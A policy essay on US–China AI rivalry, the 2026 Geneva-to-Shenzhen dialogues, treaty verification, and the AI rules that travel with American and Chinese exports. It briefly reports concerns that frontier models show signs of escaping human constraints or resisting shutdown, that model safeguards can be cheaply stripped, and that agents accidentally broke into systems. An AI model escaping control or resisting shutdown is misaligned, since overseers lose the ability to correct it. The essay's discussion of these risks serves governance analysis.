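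However, the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) have all said they want to build general AI. Their companies spend much less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this could reflect a shortage of money and chips more than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, the bet might make sense once they had more of both.

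Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to general AI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, thinks general AI will have to interact with the physical world. A programme based on this view might look like ordinary robotics to Americans.

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay suggests that at least some in the Party see AI as more than another industrial tool. Officials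 who fear superintelligence might want limits on it, or they might decide that they can't let the Americans build it first.

It seems likely that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence and that their government has not yet organised the country to do it. That could change quickly, so an agreement would have to work even if China later decided to race.

### How talk of a race could start one

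Rendall and colleagues warn that describing AI development as a race could start one. Suppose American officials announce that they are racing to superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the world. Chinese officials could be alarmed without sharing these beliefs, because a rival that expects permanent dominance is dangerous even if it is wrong. They start a national project as insurance. American intelligence discovers it, and officials in Washington treat it as proof that they were right.

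Race framing can also weaken people who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its action plan. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Trump had called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media had accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help America.

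Transformer traces American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when asking for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

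Amodei, Aschenbrenner and a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt made a more principled case, based on what powerful AI could do in the wrong hands. Some people moved between positions. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The same year, he and Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposes a race to superintelligence.

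Many of these people stood to gain from race framing, but that doesn't make it false, and the Chinese government did write the 2017 plan. Nine years of American talk about a race have also not produced a centralised Chinese project, which counts against the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The effect may be weak, or the chip controls that race framing helped to justify may so far have kept China from pursuing the project that the talk encouraged.

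### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks.

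That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House's written summary, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement didn't require either country to give up any system or allow verification, and probably neither had planned to let a computer decide when to launch.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the administration's change of mind to alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model, shortly before Trump visited China in May 2026. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the next talks would be the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed Chinese officials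 for an incident channel in meetings before the September summit.

The two governments then published separate accounts of what Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American account from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The official Chinese text appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

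| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | The same |

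The American text uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term. The difference could mislead readers, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American text doesn't commit anyone to discuss AI vastly better than humans.

Neither account defines an incident, which is a more serious gap. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that what each side would have to tell the other is also unclear. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital by accident, an early call could keep China from mistaking the break-in for an attack. But nothing in the published texts requires the United States to make that call, and the company might not notice the break-in for days, as happened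 at OpenAI in July.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit ended, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

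On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could be useful to both, but it included no commitment to slow AI development. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

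Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear exactly what they agreed on AI. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails". China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

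The next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first rule would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might cover only the decision to start a war.

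Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks contains either version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The Shenzhen agreement is weaker in this respect than the Lima agreement, which at least exists in writing.

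### Cheap agreements and expensive ones

Rivals in a race can still agree on some things, as the US and China did in 2026. Their talks advanced while Washington tightened chip controls and Trump resisted new curbs at home to preserve America's lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The two armed forces also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

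None of this requires either country to delay a model, open a data centre to inspectors or give up any chips. Both would probably want a way to report accidents however hard they were racing. So the record is consistent with the narrower claim that racing blocks agreements that would reduce a country's capability. A better test would be an agreement to hold back a model that one side had finished and wanted to use.

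Agreements in which each side gives up little can still lead to ones in which they give up more. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, during an arms race, and that summer signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years later. A delay that long might be acceptable in a slow AI takeoff but would be far too long in a fast one.

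Researchers at CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, warn that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments act more consistently with their stated aims. Bessent illustrated the problem by announcing the military agreement and saying, in the same interview, that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

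The revival of the talks doesn't clearly support either strategy. Officials returned to negotiations because a frontier laboratory had built something that frightened them. With less frontier development, the two countries would have had less reason to negotiate, but there would also have been less risk for an agreement to address.

### Does a lead help or hinder?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope that the United States, if it leads, could offer other countries a share in its technology in return for limits on how they use it. A lead gives a country something to trade. The United States could, for instance, relax its chip controls if China accepted inspections, or offer access to American models. Brookings lists both subjects among the issues the dialogue has to settle.

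This leverage may already be weakening. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, as those companies try to build their own. An offer of slightly better chips is worth little to a government that wants to stop depending on American ones. Bessent thinks the Chinese are probably many years behind, and if he's right, the very best chips might still tempt them. But an American administration that regards its lead in chips as its main protection is unlikely to offer them.

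A lead also gives the leader less reason to sign. Trump argued in September that America was far ahead and so shouldn't slow down. For the follower, a freeze at current levels would make second place permanent. The United States met this problem in 1946, when it alone had nuclear weapons and proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. The two countries agreed to limit missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

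Near-equality alone isn't enough for an agreement, because in most race models that is also when a country gains most by breaking a pause. It might help to cap what both countries may build next while letting the follower catch up to the cap. The leader would then give up its future lead, so it would agree only if it feared losing control of the next models more than it valued building them first.

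So a frontier-first strategy seems to make agreement harder in most cases. The main exception is when the leading country says in advance what it would trade its lead for, and its rival believes it. The Trump administration has not publicly said what it would accept in such a trade.

### What wide adoption does

A government with an adoption-first strategy should give up little by promising not to train a superintelligence, because it expects its prosperity to come from hospitals and factories using existing models. If this describes China, then China could readily sign such an agreement, and Xi's repeated calls for human control may be sincere.

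It also explains why Americans might distrust such an offer. A treaty that stopped the next generation of frontier models would make the United States give up a lead, while China would give up only an aspiration. To accept, the United States would have to count removing the risk from its own laboratories as a benefit of the treaty. Officials who favour adoption often don't. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction". Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would lose nothing from a ban but would have no reason to spend years negotiating one.

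Wide adoption also increases the number of parties whose compliance matters. Two governments could control most of today's frontier training, but if they export chips and data centres around the world, more countries will be able to train or improve powerful models. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% with two parties, 60% with ten and 36% with 20. Real countries' decisions aren't independent, because countries influence one another. The parties also don't matter equally to every treaty, since a small country with few chips can't do much damage to one on superintelligence but could do a great deal to one on biological misuse.

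Hosted models avoid part of this problem, because two governments can regulate a few dozen providers. No treaty can take back released weights. An agreement could stop the next release, but people could keep improving the models they already had, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2. Each open release permanently reduces what a later agreement can achieve. This is a strong reason to negotiate about open weights early. Brookings counts them among the dialogue's unsettled issues.

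Agreement would be most likely between countries that adopt AI through hosted services and have little interest in racing. Neither the United States nor China quite fits, because the United States has the hosted services but wants to stay ahead. China's stated plans are mostly about adoption, but its companies release their models' weights.

### What inspectors could check

Trust matters less if each side can check what the other is doing. Three things would need checking, and they present quite different problems.

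**Computing power** is the easiest to check. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts, so satellites can find the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment. A handful of companies make the chips and the machines for producing them, so inspectors can compare the number of chips sold with the number they can find. American chip controls complicate that comparison by encouraging China to make its own chips, for which only China has full records.

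The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount behind GPT-4, and require countries to declare any cluster with the power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The two limits go together because a cluster small enough to go undeclared would take years to reach the training limit. An H100 in ordinary use performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years, while 1,000 would need about a month. Inspectors could therefore ignore a laboratory with ten chips. But if better algorithms kept halving the computation needed for a given capability every nine months, as in the estimate Pilz and colleagues cite, that capability would take a sixteenth as much computation after three years. The 16 chips could then reach it in under four months, so the limits would have to keep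 falling.

**Training runs** are harder to verify, because a building full of chips looks the same from outside whatever the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same results. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a banned run, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one used for that run.

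That figure assumes that the country has declared all its chips and can't falsify what the chips save. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) therefore describe six largely independent methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Some rely on security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They think that states could eventually check compliance this way, but that much of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined cheating. A government that wants the option of an agreement in 2028 would have to fund this work now.

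Wide adoption complicates these checks. A country serving AI to a billion people needs enormous data centres, and it can switch many of the same chips to training overnight. If a treaty limits training but not adoption, inspectors must tell training from customer use without reading customers' private conversations. This gets harder as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a model in training then does much the same work as it does for a customer.

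**Releases** are easy to detect because outsiders can test a model as soon as a company posts its weights. But a release can't be undone, so checks for violations would have to come earlier, for example through joint testing or advance notice to the other government. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could be a first step, and China's interim rule that companies must register certain AI exports in advance gives Beijing some of the information it would need to provide such notice. A secret transfer of weights to another government would be much harder to detect than a public release.

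### A wider agreement

Britain wants an agreement that includes more countries. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

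The G20 includes the United States, China and many of the countries now building data centres, so it suits the problem of many parties better than a dialogue between two. But the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same division between the leaders in Shenzhen. Both governments have now endorsed human control in some form, so Burnham may well get agreement on a sentence about it. Independent checks would be harder to negotiate, because governments would have to let outsiders examine their companies' most valuable models.

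## The rules that travel with American and Chinese AI exports

A country that never joins the Manchester Compact will still get some AI rules with the models, chips and services it imports. Most of these rules concern trade, cybersecurity and political influence. Very few would stop someone from using an imported model to make a pathogen, and the most effective of those come only with hosted services.

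### The American AI Exports Program

The United States wants to sell its whole AI stack as a package. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) presents the programme as a way to extend American leadership. A Commerce under secretary hoped it would base the world's next AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values".

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed terms. A group of companies must offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. In return, American officials promote the package to foreign buyers and may help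 with export licences and finance.

Some of the terms bear on catastrophic risk. Applicants must describe their cybersecurity measures, which make it harder to steal or hijack a system. They must also identify buyers, uses or technical features that could fall under export controls, although they don't need to have a buyer yet. But testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or resists human control is not among the required contents of a proposal or the criteria for judging it. Officials could raise these dangers under "other risk-mitigation considerations", but they aren't required to.

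Under the rules, a model's eligibility depends mostly on who made it. An American company may build a package around a French open-weight model if the company handles deployment, security and support itself, but it may not use a Chinese model. A Chinese model would therefore be ineligible even if it had passed every safety test, and an American model could qualify without being tested.

By 6 July 2026 the government had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It planned to decide on each application within 60 days of finding it complete.

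### China's action plan and its new organisation

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan describes AI as a possible international public good that also brings unprecedented risks (Xinhua, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) explain that Beijing uses the plan to promote open source and "equal rights to develop and use AI", in contrast to American export controls.

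The plan also has a safety section that calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and shared information about threats. This section is closer to a policy on catastrophic risk than anything in the American call for proposals, but it is a statement of aims and does not bind any company or government.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a firmer legal basis, a founding agreement that 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. The first members included Russia, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran and Viet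 Nam were among the countries that signed two weeks later, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. He also said China was still working to get the organisation running, so for now it has members and a headquarters but few rules to pass on.

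The World AI Cooperation Organization's planned work is mostly technical. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open source. Safe and trustworthy AI is among the objectives, but none of these functions is to test models or limit dangerous ones. Support for open source could increase misuse risk if it extended to model weights that help people make weapons. The standards could still cover safety. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that a Chinese official said in 2025 that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

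Beijing also wants influence. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by India's World, thinks China hopes to win support in poorer countries for a "state-centric" vision of technology. He may be right, but the members have their own reasons to join. WAICO at least offers small countries membership, whereas the American programme treats them as customers. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi has said AI shouldn't be a "solo performance" by one country, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.

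### Europe regulates as a buyer

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI in the importing market, covering any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt it. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover from August 2026.

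These duties address catastrophic risk much more directly than either exporter's programme. The accompanying voluntary code covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Laos could copy the Act, but few developers would change a model to keep Laotian customers. Laos might still benefit from Europe's rules, since a company that has tested a model and fixed a fault for Europe will often sell the same model elsewhere. Laos would benefit less from filters, which a provider can switch off outside Europe.

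The EU has also ratified a Council of Europe convention on AI, and countries outside Europe, including Canada and Japan, have signed it (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has much less to do with pandemics or uncontrollable AI.

### What arrives with a model

If a health ministry downloaded a Chinese model instead of using a hosted American one, the licence would probably contain no safety rules, though a clause against making weapons wouldn't deter a terrorist anyway. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers had moved to much freer terms. Alibaba had limited some of its 2024 models to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. But Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 came with standard open-source licences that allow almost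 any use, modification or resale. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2 added a condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit Moonshot.

With the hosted model, the ministry would also get the provider's usage policy and monitoring, without the country having to pass a law or hire anyone to enforce it. This does more to prevent misuse than any other rule that comes with an import, but it also lets a foreign company see the ministry's requests. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that people who use Chinese developers' own apps and services may expose their data to the Chinese government, and that running the model locally greatly reduces this risk. But a ministry that runs the model locally to protect its patients' privacy loses the provider's monitoring and would need to arrange its own.

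Both models would have restrictions trained into them. A Chinese developer's model has to be legal in China, so political censorship can affect its data and training. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers have found that users can remove this censorship fairly easily. The same is true of a model's refusals to help with weapons. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimate in a joint report that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. A terrorist would take the trouble to remove the safety training, but a school that uses a model unmodified may import its censorship without noticing.

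Chips give an exporter more lasting control because few countries can make advanced ones. Washington could license exports only to buyers that guard their data centres, screen their customers and report very large training runs. These conditions would help against both theft and secret projects. Foreign policy also affects who gets chips. In July 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East carried a headline about the United States relaxing its chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict. The relaxed terms may still have included strict security, but the stated reason was unrelated to AI safety.

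Technical standards can outlast the contract that introduced them, because local companies build their own products to fit them. The American programme favours the cybersecurity standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology but accepts "comparable frameworks" suited to the buyer's market, which gives an importing country some room to propose its own standards. A standard could specify a test for dangerous biological capabilities as well as a data format, though neither exporter's programme currently requires such a test.

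Training for officials could matter most in countries that have no AI regulator. Xi has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If these were divided equally among WAICO's 37 members besides China, each would get about 27 a year. In the American programme, training is an optional part of a proposal. Even a small number of places could be valuable if they went to people who learned to test imported models and investigate incidents, but training engineers to install Chinese products would mainly increase adoption.

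### How dependent are importers?

The Stanford brief shows that Chinese open-weight models had spread widely by late 2025. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. In September, 63% of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model.

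Downloads are a poor measure of dependence, as Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge. A bank that downloads one model and uses it to serve millions of customers adds less to the count than a hobbyist who downloads ten and uses none. It matters more who controls the hardware and software around the model. For example, Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa. A customer could take the same weights to another host, but would have to move its data and applications too.

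The two House committees published a much more alarming account in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They quote an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees say that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sell at a loss, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

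The committees' purpose is adversarial, and their first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". The State Council's aim is public and quite similar to Washington's hopes for its own exports. The phrase about binding is stronger evidence that China wants to create dependence, but it comes from researchers and may not reflect official policy. Meinhardt and colleagues also describe a less centralised system, in which DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct help from the state.

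The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress had to set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. They are right that a renamed and modified model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. But by their own account, replacing a model can take months, while replacing the equipment took years. A country that keeps its data portable and tests a second model in advance could probably switch even faster.

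### Does market share give an exporter power over safety?

Suppose American technology reached the 80% share of the world that David Sacks hopes for, and testers then found that the most popular American model gave real help with making a dangerous virus. The provider could correct a hosted model that day, but people who wanted such help would keep any copies they had downloaded. A large share of downloads would not make the developer any better able to recall them.

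Even a hosted provider can block a terrorist only from its own service, and that person can then try one of the models used by the other 20% of the world. Market share is therefore much more useful for preventing accidents than deliberate attacks. Repairing 80% of systems might prevent about 80% of the harm from accidents, but one capable model without safeguards may be enough for an attack.

The power to cut off a service also worries importers, because exporters can use it for purposes other than safety. In July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to the company. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. Such cutoffs give governments a good reason to prefer open weights. Each one made over a political dispute makes hosted services less attractive, although these are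 the services an exporter can make safest. China's customers may have similar worries, since the House committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

### Could two blocs share a safety floor?

Kapoor and Saad think the launch of WAICO makes separate American and Chinese AI blocs more likely. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese commentary that also describes two paths, one open and led by China, the other based on American export controls. But countries don't divide this neatly. Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO and can still buy American services, while India, which belongs to neither camp, did not join, according to an article summarised by CPPR, an Indian research centre.

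Blocs could make a common minimum standard harder to reach. Exporters competing for the same customer have a reason to ask for fewer tests. Rules based on which country a model comes from also don't reward its developer for making it safer. Neither WAICO nor the American programme brings the two countries' officials together.

The blocs would need to agree only on a short list of conditions, without settling their wider disagreements over censorship, trade and open source. Before promoting a model abroad, each exporter could test whether it helps with biological weapons, hacks autonomously or resists shutdown, and withhold the weights if it does. Each could also promise to tell importing countries about serious incidents. The list could build on CAISI, DeepSeek's release policy and the European code, which already cover many of the same dangers.

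Rival exporters have agreed on common rules before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers of nuclear technology met in London and set conditions for their exports, including international inspections. They remained competitors, and the two superpowers remained enemies. Reactors are much easier to track than model weights, so a similar agreement on AI would have to apply its conditions before the weights are released.

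Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026), in *Moving beyond competition*, recommend building international AI policy one domain at a time. That approach suits this problem because governments could start with biology and leave arguments about political content for later. Meinhardt and colleagues think Americans can discuss incident reporting and risk management with China without revealing sensitive technology. The United Nations offers forums for these discussions. More than 140 countries co-sponsored a 2024 resolution on helping others build AI capacity, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, and a new scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance were due to begin work in 2026.

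Importing countries could also ask for the minimum standard themselves. If Indonesia, Brazil and Kazakhstan all required the same test report from American and Chinese suppliers, neither would lose a sale to the other by providing it. Small countries could accept the same report without running their own laboratories, and they could have an outside body repeat the tests on any open-weight model without the developer's permission.

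Having two blocs makes a common minimum standard harder to negotiate, but each government could introduce one in its own bloc without the other's consent. The Commerce Department plans further calls for proposals from groups of companies formed around particular foreign deals, and could require test results in the next call. China could put the same tests into WAICO's first guidelines or make them a condition of its licences for open-source exports.
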